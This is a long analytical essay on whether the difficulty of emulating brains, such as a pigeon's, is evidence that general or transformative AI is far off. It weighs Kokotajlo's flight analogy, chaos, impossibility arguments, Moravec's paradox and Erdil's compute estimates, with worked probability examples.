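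A 400-gram pigeon that moved mass as inefficiently as the Flyer would need 12 to 36 megajoules to cover 1,800 km, a distance from which homing pigeons have returned. Fat holds about 38 kilojoules per gram, so the bird would have to burn between 300 and 950 grams of it, roughly one to two times its own weight, and would never get home. Inefficiency mattered less to the Wrights because they could buy more petrol.

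Efficiency was therefore essential to birds but much less important to the first aeroplanes. This is why Kokotajlo thinks an animal's reliance on some property is only weak evidence that a machine needs it.

Aeroplanes show that engineers can get one valuable ability without emulation, and in some respects exceed what any bird can do. However, nobody has built a machine that does everything a pigeon does, so aeroplanes don't show that engineers can get all of an animal's abilities this way, which is what general AI would require. Kokotajlo can accept this because he is forecasting transformative AI, and he suggests that powerful tools for research and development might be enough. The aeroplane is a less useful precedent for Heninger's claim about AI that does everything a bird does.

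### Two tests for a good objection

Kokotajlo doesn't dismiss every argument from the brain. He objects to those that go no further than saying that brains have some property X, that X matters to how they work, that nobody knows how to give it to an AI, and that evolution took a long time to produce it. Even if transformative AI were only a few years away, one could still find plenty of properties like that. To be any good, he says, the argument has to establish two more things:

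- Transformative AI probably needs X.
- Engineers probably won't get X soon after they have enough size and training time.

Energy efficiency in flight fails the first test, and steering fails the second. Kokotajlo suspects that someone in 1895 could have plausibly argued that each would delay flight for a long time.

His example from AI is data efficiency, or how much a learner gets out of a given amount of experience. People learn many things from far fewer examples than artificial networks need. That alone doesn't pass either test, but Kokotajlo builds a better argument from it. AI that transforms the world would have to run companies, lead armies or design computer chips, and it couldn't practice these jobs millions of times. If it learned them slowly, it would make many serious mistakes, and its skills might be out of date by the time it acquired them. That would pass the first test.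 The evidence for the second is that researchers have tried for decades to make networks learn from less data. Bigger networks need less, but even networks a few orders of magnitude larger may still need more than people do.

Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but doesn't accept it, partly because he made up some of its claims for the example and thinks some are false. Later in 2021, the EfficientZero system learned to play Atari games at about a human level from roughly two hours of play. This counts against the claim that decades of failure predict decades more. It is much weaker evidence about jobs like running a company, because a computer game gives clear scores and lets the player start again after every mistake.

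The tests also apply to the biology in Heninger's post. The magnetic compass fails the first one, since a machine can carry a magnetometer. Learning, or changing one's connections through experience, may pass it, because an AI that does most human jobs probably has to learn on the job in some way. But showing that a pigeon's synapses follow complicated rules doesn't show that AI has to use the same rules, or that engineers will be slow to find others that work.

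Kokotajlo's tests also work with probabilities, which matters because forecasters rarely know that a property is necessary. If a forecaster reasonably gives a 30% chance that X is necessary and a 50% chance that it would then be slow to obtain, the chance that X delays AI is 15%. That number deserves some weight, but it comes from beliefs about X and AI and depends little on the complexity of the brain.

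### How much is "almost zero"?

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to the claim that fine biological detail matters for intelligence, so that AI without it would be much harder to build. She gives AI a 50% chance of arriving by some date if detail matters and a 90% chance if it doesn't. Her overall forecast is

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78

or 78%. She then learns that emulating an animal is very hard. Say that hard emulation is 90% likely if detail matters and 70% likely if it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that detail matters is now

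(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.36

and her forecast is 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.9, or about 76%. The following table changes only the second of those two likelihoods.

| Chance of hard emulation if detail matters | Chance of hard emulation if it doesn't | Chance that detail matters, after the news | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| 90% | 70% | 36% | 76% |
| 90% | 45% | 46% | 72% |
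| 90% | 10% | 79% | 58% |

The top row follows from a literal reading of Kokotajlo's thought experiment. If the brain would look the same in both worlds, its appearance isn't evidence for either one. The second row is a milder version of his view and is close enough to "almost zero" for most purposes. The forecast drops by 20 points in the bottom row, which is a large update.

The inputs are invented, but they show where the disagreement lies. Anyone defending the bottom row would have to believe that if intelligence had a simple basis, brains would almost always be easy to copy, which is hard to believe about anything that evolved. The principles behind a fixed wing are fairly simple, yet a bird is extraordinarily hard to emulate. The five reasons above all suggest that the number in the second column should be high, and a value between the first and second rows seems about right.

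The result doesn't depend much on the 50% either. If AI had only a 10% chance of arriving in time when detail matters, the forecast would start at 66%, and the likelihoods in the second row would lower it to 62%. These figures leave out the separate loss from a slower emulation route.

If researchers built simple artificial networks as large as a human brain, trained them for the equivalent of a lifetime, and found that they couldn't do some important task, that would change the forecast much more than difficulty with emulation does. Such a failure would be far more likely if detail matters than if it doesn't. It would also test AI directly, while difficulty with emulation is mostly evidence about biology.

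### A simple learner inside a complicated brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, makes a related argument that doesn't depend on birds. He thinks building AI inspired by the brain would be far easier than understanding the brain, because a learning algorithm can be much simpler than what it produces.

A programmer can write the rule for training an artificial neural network in a few pages of code. The trained network may have billions of connection strengths, and nobody can fully explain what they all do. A scientist who found such a network and tried to understand it connection by connection would struggle, and might reasonably conclude that building one was beyond human ability, even though the people who trained it never needed to understand it that way.

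An adult brain is also partly the result of learning. Much of its wiring stores facts, habits and skills that the person has picked up, and an emulation of that person has to include them. Someone building a machine that learns as well as the brain does can leave them out and let the machine learn for itself.

The size of the genome gives a rough idea of how much shorter the instructions for growing a brain are than a description of the finished brain. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the total is about 750 megabytes, much of which concerns other parts of the body. Schons's figure for simulating a human brain, 1 to 3 petabytes, is over a million times larger.

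This doesn't quite prove that the learning algorithm is simple. A genome works only inside a living cell, and carrying out its instructions depends heavily on the cell's chemistry. 750 megabytes could also hold a very complicated program. Even a short program can be hard to find, and evolution found this one through an enormous search.

Byrnes's argument helps explain why finding learning rules may be less of a problem for AI than for brain emulation. Someone emulating a brain has to find the rules that real synapses follow, whereas an AI developer can use any rule that learns well. Backpropagation is probably not how brains learn, so it would be a mistake to use it in an emulation, but it has worked very well in artificial networks.

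Heninger could reply that he is asking for a generic bird, so a modeller needn't copy what an adult pigeon has learned either. The modeller could emulate a hatchling and raise it in a virtual loft. This would be easier, but it would still require the right learning rules and instincts, and there would still be no wiring diagram of a hatchling. Of these inherited traits, only the ones that make learning work are likely to matter to an AI developer.

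### Can one example carry this much weight?

Flight is a single case, and Kokotajlo chose it. He calls it weak evidence for Shorty's milestone and would like a more thorough study of attempts to design something with an obvious biological counterpart. Such a study might find less encouraging cases. Readers of his essay suggested tiny robots that copy themselves, as bacteria do. Engineers can already make very small and precise objects, but it isn't clear that more precision would bring them much closer to an artificial bacterium. Readers also suggested nuclear fusion, which occurs naturally in stars. A modern Shorty might have said for decades that temperature and pressure were the key variables and that stronger magnets would solve the remaining problems.

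There is a simple way to see how little one case can do. Take all the abilities that have a simple artificial version, and ask how often the natural version is nevertheless very hard to copy. Somebody with no idea could start at 50% and apply Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success after s successes in n cases as

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

One success in one case raises the estimate from 50% to 67%. If we use these figures as the chance that emulation is hard when detail doesn't matter, the forecast above would be about 73% before considering flight and 75% afterwards. The rule also assumes that the case was drawn at random. Kokotajlo picked flight because it seemed to fit, so even this small increase is probably too large. His argument therefore has to rest mainly on his five reasons, which don't depend on the aeroplane.

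Flight may also have been an unusually easy problem. It evolved at least four times, while human-level intelligence evolved once. Shulman and Bostrom's observation selection effect makes that one case hard to interpret, but that one case is no evidence that intelligence is as easy as flight.

The more damaging objection is that people identified the key variable only afterwards. Kokotajlo counts his guess about engines as a successful prediction because he made it before he saw the data. But he already knew that planes exist, that they have engines, and roughly when people invented them. The critic who complained about the order of magnitude also called the example a retrodiction, and that seems right. To make a real prediction, someone in 1890 would have had to choose power-to-weight over wing area, stability or the strength of materials, and then give a date. Inventors of the time disagreed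 about which of these mattered most. Langley put great effort into his engine, while Wilbur Wright thought balance was the main problem.

Kokotajlo believes that size and training time play the same part in AI, but he says that the essay doesn't argue for this. Someone who accepts everything he says about evolution can still think that the key variable is something else, or that nobody has found it yet. That person should give a wider range of dates for general AI than Shorty does, but has no reason to go back to treating the brain's complexity as a measure of the difficulty.

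Open Philanthropy used a larger set of cases when it estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes how the grantmaker compared a number of evolved systems with designed ones to see which were generally better. Open Philanthropy then assumed that AI would be one order of magnitude worse than nature. This is a cautious way to use biology, since it allows for engineers doing worse than evolution without requiring them to reproduce what evolution built. Forecasters still have to decide whether a tenfold disadvantage that fits engines and wings also fits minds.

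## Could brains do something that machines cannot match without copying them?

If some mental abilities depended on biological details that no simpler design could replace, engineers could add as much computing power as they liked and still lack those abilities until they copied the relevant part of a brain. A tenfold handicap would hardly matter by comparison. A large update to an AI forecast needs something like this to be true. The forecaster in the flight example gave a 30% chance that fine detail matters. If an argument persuaded her to raise that to 90%, her forecast for AI would fall from 78% to 54%.

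### Chaos, and whether small details average out

Soon after the bird post, Heninger argued that the difficulty extends well beyond one organ. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) claim that chaos in the brain makes emulating it on an ordinary computer "wildly more difficult", and perhaps impossible.

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. For a simple example, take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop the whole part if there is one, and repeat. These two sequences start 0.0001 apart:

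| Step | First sequence | Second sequence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1234 | 0.1235 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.9744 | 0.9760 | 0.0016 |
| 8 | 0.5904 | 0.6160 | 0.0256 |
| 12 | 0.4464 | 0.8560 | 0.4096 |

The gap doubles at every step, and after twelve steps the first sequence is useless for predicting the second. Starting the sequences a thousand times closer together would delay this by only about ten steps, because ten doublings multiply the gap by 1,024.

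Small errors also grow quickly in at least some nervous tissue. According to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), uncertainty about the state of certain connected neurons in guinea pigs doubles every 5 to 10 milliseconds, and uncertainty about a human brain during an epileptic seizure doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Suppose a copy of a brain starts with an error a billion times too small to affect behaviour. The error would matter after 30 doublings, which take 9 to 15 seconds at the seizure's rate and less than a third of a second at the guinea pig's. Making the copy a thousand times more accurate would delay this by 3 to 5 seconds at best.

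Chaos also affects how much detail the model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale separation requires a level below which details average out. If a neuron amplifies tiny disturbances among its proteins, a modeller has to model the proteins instead of treating the neuron as a simple unit. If the proteins amplify the jostling of atoms, the modeller has to model the atoms too. Each finer level takes far more computation. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) collects estimates of 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second for a human brain modelled as simple neurons, and 10^43 for a model that includes the random motion of molecules.

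Some of the evidence for chaos is good. Experimenters flashed a light at the retinas of salamanders and people. Up to nine flashes a second, the neurons responded to every flash in the same way. Above nine, the response repeated only every second flash, above twelve only every fourth, and above fifteen it became chaotic. Repeated doubling of this kind is a well-known route to chaos. But AI Impacts also finds non-chaotic behaviour at every scale, and reports that researchers disagree about whether normal activity across the whole brain is chaotic or just noisy. Nobody has traced an unbroken chain of amplification from atoms to behaviour, though Heninger and Johnson think one probably exists in some part of the brain some of the time.

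They extend this argument from copying brains to AI by suggesting that evolution would have removed most of the chaos if it did nothing useful. Some human skill might therefore depend on amplifying atomic-scale or quantum events, and an ordinary computer might be unable to reproduce that skill. They call this a possible "major barrier" to general AI, though not necessarily to transformative AI.

But predicting what a person will do is a different task from doing things as well as that person. Although weather forecasts become useless after about ten days, a weather model that runs for a year still produces believable storms, just not the ones that actually occur. The two number sequences above have the same long-run average, 0.5, but neither predicts the other. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of an emulation allows its behavior to diverge from the original brain's.

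A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post argued that people can reliably do very unlikely things, such as travelling to the moon, so there must be some regular process behind their success. Chaos can't supply that regularity, since its results are unpredictable. It can supply useful variety, but so can a random number generator.

The rabbit's sense of smell is probably the best counterexample. Neurons in the part of a rabbit's brain that handles smells normally fire chaotically, but when the rabbit detects a smell it has learned, they settle into a regular rhythm specific to that smell. If AI Impacts is right that the chaos acts as a kind of memory that lets the brain quickly retrieve any of these rhythms, then the chaos does more than supply randomness. But a computer can store and recognise smells in other ways. It can also run chaotic equations, as modellers have done since they first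 simulated single neurons.

Heninger and Johnson add that the statistics of brain chaos may shift unpredictably, so a modeller may not be able to imitate even typical behaviour. This would be a serious problem for an emulation, but much less of one for someone building a machine to do a job, who can judge the machine by its results. The presence of chaos also does not show that it is useful, because connecting parts can be enough to produce it. Two pendulums that swing regularly on their own become chaotic when one hangs from the other, and a brain contains billions of connected parts. Evolution may simply have tolerated chaos where it did little harm.

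Recent AI bears on this argument because computer chips keep every bit at 0 or 1 so that small disturbances don't spread. The language models of 2025 and 2026 therefore work without amplifying atomic noise, and when varied output is needed, they typically use a random number generator. Each human ability they match is one that doesn't require chaos, though their successes can't show that every human ability works without it.

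Quantum theories of mind would be a bigger obstacle. The physicist Roger Penrose proposed that consciousness involves a quantum process that no computer could calculate, and he and Stuart Hameroff place it in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. If intelligence required such a process, no program could match a person, however it was designed. AI Impacts considers Penrose's theory likely to be at least partly wrong and describes the microtubule theory as a minority view. It knows of no evidence that human brains amplify quantum effects as the bird's compass may do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks Penrose is asking reasonable questions but rejects his answers. Even if Penrose were right, Chalmers's reply would still apply, because engineers could try to build a device that uses the same process.

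### The brain as a system that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the thesis of their earlier book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that general AI is mathematically impossible. They are strict materialists and don't claim that the mind contains anything beyond physics. The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport, who taught at the same university as Smith, set out the book's argument in a critical review. Slightly condensed, it goes like this:

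1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Nobody can build a mathematical model that predicts what a complex system will do.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires such a model.
4. So general AI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term. A complex system evolves, takes in and gives off energy, and depends on its context, and the set of states it can be in keeps changing. They contrast such systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour can be captured by explicit equations.

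Their formal case rests on the claim that complex systems are non-ergodic, meaning that the average over one long history can differ from the average over many histories at the same moment. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of gamblers grows by 5% per round. But a gambler who wins half the time multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5% per round. If everyone starts with $100, then after 100 rounds a few enormous winners have raised the average to about $13,150, while the typical gambler has about 50 cents.

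Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A program learns from a sample of past cases and is theoretically guaranteed to perform well only if future cases come from the same distribution. Human life keeps producing situations that no past sample represents, so they conclude that nobody can collect adequate training data for general intelligence.

This is a fair warning about relying on a trained system in unfamiliar situations. But a system may still work without a guarantee, and people have no guarantee either. They too learn only from the past and have to act in a changing world. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, asks why an AI should have to predict exactly when people don't. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, whereas Rapaport would be satisfied if the cars had fewer serious accidents than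 human drivers.

Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger case against the claim that physics guarantees success. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture, and that the simulation would need equations and starting conditions for roughly 10^26 interacting particles and for the surroundings they exchange energy with. Nobody could measure all of that. Chalmers's argument for emulation faces the same practical difficulty, because it relied on simulating microscopic physics as closely as one likes. But simulating a generic brain would require only a plausible starting state, and a coarser model might work without tracking most of the particles.

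The third premise, which moves the argument from copying a brain to matching its abilities, is the weakest. Landgrebe and Smith use a shaken bottle of water as an example of non-ergodic behaviour, and the turbulent air around a wing presumably also qualifies. Nobody can predict every eddy in that air, but aeroplanes still fly because engineers use approximate models, test their designs and correct errors in flight. Rapaport says most AI researchers want to simulate intelligence, not emulate a brain.

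He also doubts the second premise. The book claims that complex systems don't meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model, which leaves open whether someone will invent another type. One work it cites on complex systems calls them "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that they are incomprehensible. So the impossibility result is at most a claim about current methods, and it mainly concerns emulation.

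Landgrebe and Smith know that recent AI seems to count against them, so they spend much of their 2026 paper criticizing the tests used to measure it. Leading systems had scored near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory.

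Memorised solutions inflate scores, but some of the flawed tests lowered them by rejecting correct programs. On SWE-bench Pro, a successor built to limit memorisation, leading models scored about 23% when it came out. Landgrebe and Smith treat the drop from earlier scores as evidence of how much those scores depended on familiar material, though they acknowledge that the new tasks were also longer and harder. But random guessing would solve almost none of these tasks, so a score of 23% shows some ability to handle new problems, and later models have scored higher.

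They point to outages at Amazon in March 2026 as an example of what can go wrong with AI-written code, but grant in a footnote that language models are very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully. This concession makes it harder to believe that learning from past data fails whenever a task involves human language and judgment, though neither point settles whether general AI is possible.

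### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

Landgrebe and Smith rely mostly on philosophy of science, whereas van Rooij, Guest and colleagues offer a mathematical proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They grant that human thinking is a form of computation and that some program could therefore reproduce it, but they claim that finding such a program by learning from human behaviour is intractable. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

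They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. Her data contain no errors, she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a suitable program of limited size definitely exists. She has to find a program A that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

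Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ contains the ones a person might show in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe s. The first term on the right is the chance of behaving like a person by accident. The second is a small improvement on that, which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

Dr. Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better than chance. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are ones people would choose, a random choice succeeds 5% of the time. With n = 1,000 and a required improvement over chance of 1/n, her program has to succeed only 5.1% of the time. Her method doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt, as long as its chance of doing so isn't negligible.

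Van Rooij and colleagues prove the task intractable by linking it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives random strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1, and is promised that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling these cases apart is intractable.

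Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method that always works. She could feed it the labelled strings as though they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on new strings. If the program beat chance, the first case would be true. If it still failed after enough attempts, the second case would almost certainly be true. She would then have a fast way to solve a problem that has no fast solution, so her learning method can't exist.

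"Intractable" means that the resources needed grow faster than any fixed power of n. For n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10^30. The claim of intractability relies on the standard assumption that the hardest problems of this type have no fast solution.

The proof seems sound as a statement about learning in general. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that it is not about people. The contradiction requires the learning method to succeed on the strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have no connection with human behaviour. The proof therefore assumes a method that can learn from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, and such a method could still fail badly on arbitrary strings.

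Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For instance, chess players mostly make legal moves, and people mostly write grammatical sentences. Guerzhoy shows that a proof that leaves out this structure can lead to false conclusions. If labelled photographs replace situations and behaviours, the same reasoning "proves" that no program can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, although programs have learned to do this. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

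Van Rooij and colleagues say that they made Dr. Ingenia's task easier than real AI research, so real AI research must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy replies that they made her task easier in some ways but possibly harder in another, by requiring her to cope with any distribution. If so, the difficulty of her task isn't a lower bound on the difficulty of real AI research.

Every learning method makes assumptions about what it will encounter. Suppose every pattern of answers to a set of yes-or-no questions is equally likely. Half of the patterns that fit the known answers give "yes" to the next question and half give "no", so every learner is right half the time. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from this kind of result that learning can be general only relative to an assumed range of tasks. This applies to both people and machines. Children learn human behaviour from limited experience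 because evolution gave them brains suited to it, and engineers have to find assumptions for machines that suit the same world.

The proof might be repaired if some important part of human behaviour were as hard to learn as arbitrary strings. For example, a person with pen and paper can work out a cryptographic hash, which scrambles a message so thoroughly that nobody can learn the rule from its inputs and outputs. Guerzhoy doubts that such cases would repair the proof. The rule may be much easier to learn if the data include the person's working. Somebody has also probably already written a program for the complicated procedures that people are known to follow, and a machine could run it without learning from examples. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that learning human-like behaviour is intractable, not that it is tractable.

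The theorem concerns matching human behaviour, whatever the machine is made of, so even a sound version wouldn't show whether biological detail matters. It also wouldn't apply to an emulation made from a brain scan, because a scan contains information that samples of behaviour don't. If learning from behaviour were hopeless, forecasts of general AI would depend more on emulation.

Behaving like a person is also different from having a person's abilities. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since 1997 without playing like them. A machine that learns from its own successes and failures doesn't need to imitate people.

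The theorem describes how difficulty grows as n increases, so no result from a particular AI system can refute it. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that we should expect impressive systems, since their failures appear only under rigorous testing. But their claim that today's systems fall short of the theorem's very low bar is hard to accept. A language model predicts the next word of a person's writing far more often than chance would allow, even when the passage is new to it. This looks like non-negligible success at one part of human behaviour. Performance may still collapse in longer and more complicated situations, but the theorem doesn't show this, so it has to be tested.

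### Is a brain something that anyone could program?

The neuroscientist Romain Brette argues in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* from his 2026 book, that neither a brain nor a person can literally be a computer, because neither is programmable. He defines programming as giving something instructions to achieve a goal. Evolution doesn't program the brain, because evolution has no goals and the genome contains no map of the brain's connections for it to edit. The brain doesn't program itself when it learns, either. Its connections change according to particular biological processes, which a cat, for example, can't use to make itself a chess player.

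Brette then turns to a result by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, that a network of simple artificial neurons can carry out any logical function if someone chooses the right connection strengths. He says the result depends on having someone to choose them. The modeller treats the neurons' activity as changing by itself and the connection strengths as settings to adjust from outside. Brains have no such division, because both change as the brain works. Nobody calls a pile of transistors a computer, even though it could also compute anything if somebody wired it up correctly.

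Brette seems right about this, at least if a computer has to be programmable. But forecasters are asking what computers can do, and his description of brains doesn't answer that. Meteorologists can simulate a hurricane even though nobody can program one. Chalmers's argument requires the brain to be a machine only in the sense that its parts follow laws, and Brette doesn't dispute that in this passage.

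His objection does count against the common but hasty argument that, because neural networks can represent almost any function, a big enough network will match a brain. Landgrebe and Smith also criticize this argument, pointing out that a suitable network may exist even if no training method can find it. Anyone who expected general AI because of this argument alone should become less confident. Brette's point about connections also fits the trouble that brain emulation researchers have had with learning.

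Otherwise he gives little reason to think that machines can't match what brains do. Evidence on whether programmable machines can do the work that people do with their unprogrammable brains has to come from the machines, and AI results from 2025 and 2026 provide some. Those results don't bear on whether brains are programmable, because a machine could pass every test people set without resembling a brain.

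## Must AI match every animal ability to transform the world?

AI might transform the world even if machines fail to match some animal abilities for another century. A forecast of transformative AI depends on whether machines will be able to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. If they can do that without a particular ability, the difficulty of building that ability doesn't affect the forecast.

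There may be several ways to have enough. AI that did all the work of scientists in developing some revolutionary technology would need one set of abilities, and AI that did most paid jobs would need another. Karnofsky's longer definition counts either as transformative. Call a set of abilities sufficient if AI that had all of them would be transformative. AI completes a set when it gets the last ability in it, and it becomes transformative when it completes any sufficient set:

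date of transformative AI = min over sufficient sets (latest date of any ability in the set)

Here is an example with invented dates:

| Ability | Date AI gets it | Needed for research? | Needed for most jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming | 2028 | Yes | Yes |
| Managing long projects | 2033 | Yes | Yes |
| Handling objects as well as a person | 2045 | No | Yes |
| Sensing magnetic fields as a bird does | 2120 | No | No |

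Suppose AI could transform the world by mastering either the set of abilities needed for research or the set needed for jobs. If it completes the research set in 2033 and the jobs set in 2045, it becomes transformative in 2033. Gaining a magnetic sense in 2200 instead of 2120 wouldn't change that date. Neither would learning to handle objects in 2060 instead of 2045, unless research turns out to need that too. An ability can delay transformative AI only if it belongs to every sufficient set that AI would otherwise complete sooner.

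A satire posted online in 2022 mocks the idea that machines must match every animal ability to transform the world. Its narrator is unimpressed by aeroplanes because no plane has ever thrown a goat off a cliff and eaten it, as eagles do, or pushed a rival's eggs out of a nest, as a cuckoo chick does. The narrator concludes that pigeons' jobs are safe and that planes are unlikely to change war or travel. One reader replied that people could probably build an aircraft that hunted goats and digested them for fuel, but nobody would bother when petrol works better. So machines may lack some abilities only because nobody wants them to have them.

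The joke works because everyone knows what planes went on to do, but we can't infer from it which abilities AI can do without. Planes also changed much less than the industrial revolution did, so transforming the whole economy could well require more abilities than transforming travel.

### Heninger's own ranking

In his 2023 overview for AI Impacts, Heninger wrote that whole brain emulation seems impossible on a classical computer. He thought general AI was more plausible but "still extraordinarily difficult or impossible". He considered transformative AI, by which he meant AI that could threaten humanity's existence, much more plausible than general AI, though still very difficult, because killing everyone would be easier than replicating everything people do or might do.

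He also listed some human abilities he considers especially hard for AI: choosing one's own final goals, creating new skills, responding well to completely new situations, and a kind of creativity that opens up new options instead of recombining old ones. A system that designed viruses for a malicious user might need few of these abilities, and it would not need a pigeon's sense of direction.

Heninger still doubted that AI would change most people's lives very much, but for an economic reason. He suggested ranking industries by how much improving each one raises overall productivity or quality of life. He guessed that energy would come first and that information technology has done extremely little so far. He mainly expected AI to keep doing impressive things without much material effect. This argument would be just as good if birds were easy to emulate, so these doubts depend very little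 on the bird post.

### Why machines learned to program before they could do laundry

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement reflect a billion years of evolution, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In his view, people aren't very good at abstract thought yet, so it seems harder than it is.

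Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, improved on this explanation in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). He thinks evolution refines a skill heavily only if the skill is old and getting better at it greatly helps an animal to survive and reproduce. Seeing, walking and grasping meet both conditions. He says age alone can't be the answer, because animals have communicated for a very long time and computers still exchange information much faster than people do. Communication was less useful to improve, because an animal gains little from being good at it when the others in its species are bad at it.

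He supports this by comparing the computation and data available to brains and AI systems. A brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, and a person has lived about a billion seconds by age 30, so a brain "trains" on 10^23 to 10^25 operations. Leading AI systems already used at least that much computation, and far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime. Erdil argues that they would be superhuman if their algorithms were as good as the brain's. The brain must therefore have better algorithms for the tasks people still do better, and evolution should have improved those algorithms most for old and vital skills.

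People misjudge these skills because nearly everyone has them. A commenter on Erdil's essay pointed out that the marathon record is about two hours, while an ordinary 30-year-old could walk the distance in about nine, or 4.5 times as long. An ordinary chess player given 4.5 times as long to think as a champion would still lose. Erdil suggests that AI will tend to automate a task earlier if the best people are far better at it than typical people with the same training. In December 2024 he expected AI to take over software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

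The order looks right so far, at least for software. Even if the leading models have memorised some solutions, their scores on SWE-bench Verified suggest that they can do a much larger share of a programmer's work than any robot can do of a plumber's.

But one can explain this order without evolution. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. If they leave out both kinds, the remaining tasks will seem easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse.

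This is a good objection to treating the paradox as a general law. It matters less to someone forecasting which human jobs AI will take over, because they can ignore tasks that people can't do or that machines have done for decades.

The essay's other explanation is that AI improves quickly where it gets fast and accurate feedback. The result of a chess game is known as soon as it ends, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments at that speed. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests, so feedback and evolution would explain progress in mathematics and software equally well. Law and management would better distinguish the two explanations. They are recent skills, so Erdil's account suggests that AI should master them fairly early, but feedback on them is slow and disputed. AI research is somewhere in between, because researchers can quickly see whether a program runs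 but may need months to find out whether a research idea was good.

We can't tell from either account when the hard tasks will become easy. Computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until about 2012, when deep learning suddenly made object recognition much better. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, draws a similar lesson. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table didn't mention answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics, which were among AI's most important abilities nine years later. Erdil thinks that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do a little, but that for other tasks a forecaster should ask what the brain needs in order to do them.

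Erdil estimates that human-level AI needs about 10^15 operations per second to run, 10^24 operations to train, a human lifetime's worth of data, and a learning algorithm that fits in well under 100 megabytes. Developers have everything except the algorithm. He assumes that finding it will take between the computation they have used so far, which he puts at 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and 10^45 operations, a physical limit on how much useful computation evolution could have done. He treats every power of ten in this range as equally likely. If developers use a thousand times more computation by 2030, they will cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives them a 16 to 20% chance of finding the algorithm. Erdil lowers this to 10% for human-level AI by 2030 to allow for errors in the model, but adds that the true chance should be significantly higher, because developers can make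 up for worse algorithms with more computation.

The range is too wide to be much use for predicting a date. But the calculation uses the brain as a guide to AI without anyone having to emulate one, so Heninger's evidence about electron spins would hardly affect it.

### What robots could do in 2026

In November 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested AI models on reasoning and physical skill at the same time. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that nine language models each had to write and run code that controlled a simulated humanoid robot, while separate software kept it balanced. The models practiced each of ten tasks five times before their scored attempts in unfamiliar scenes.

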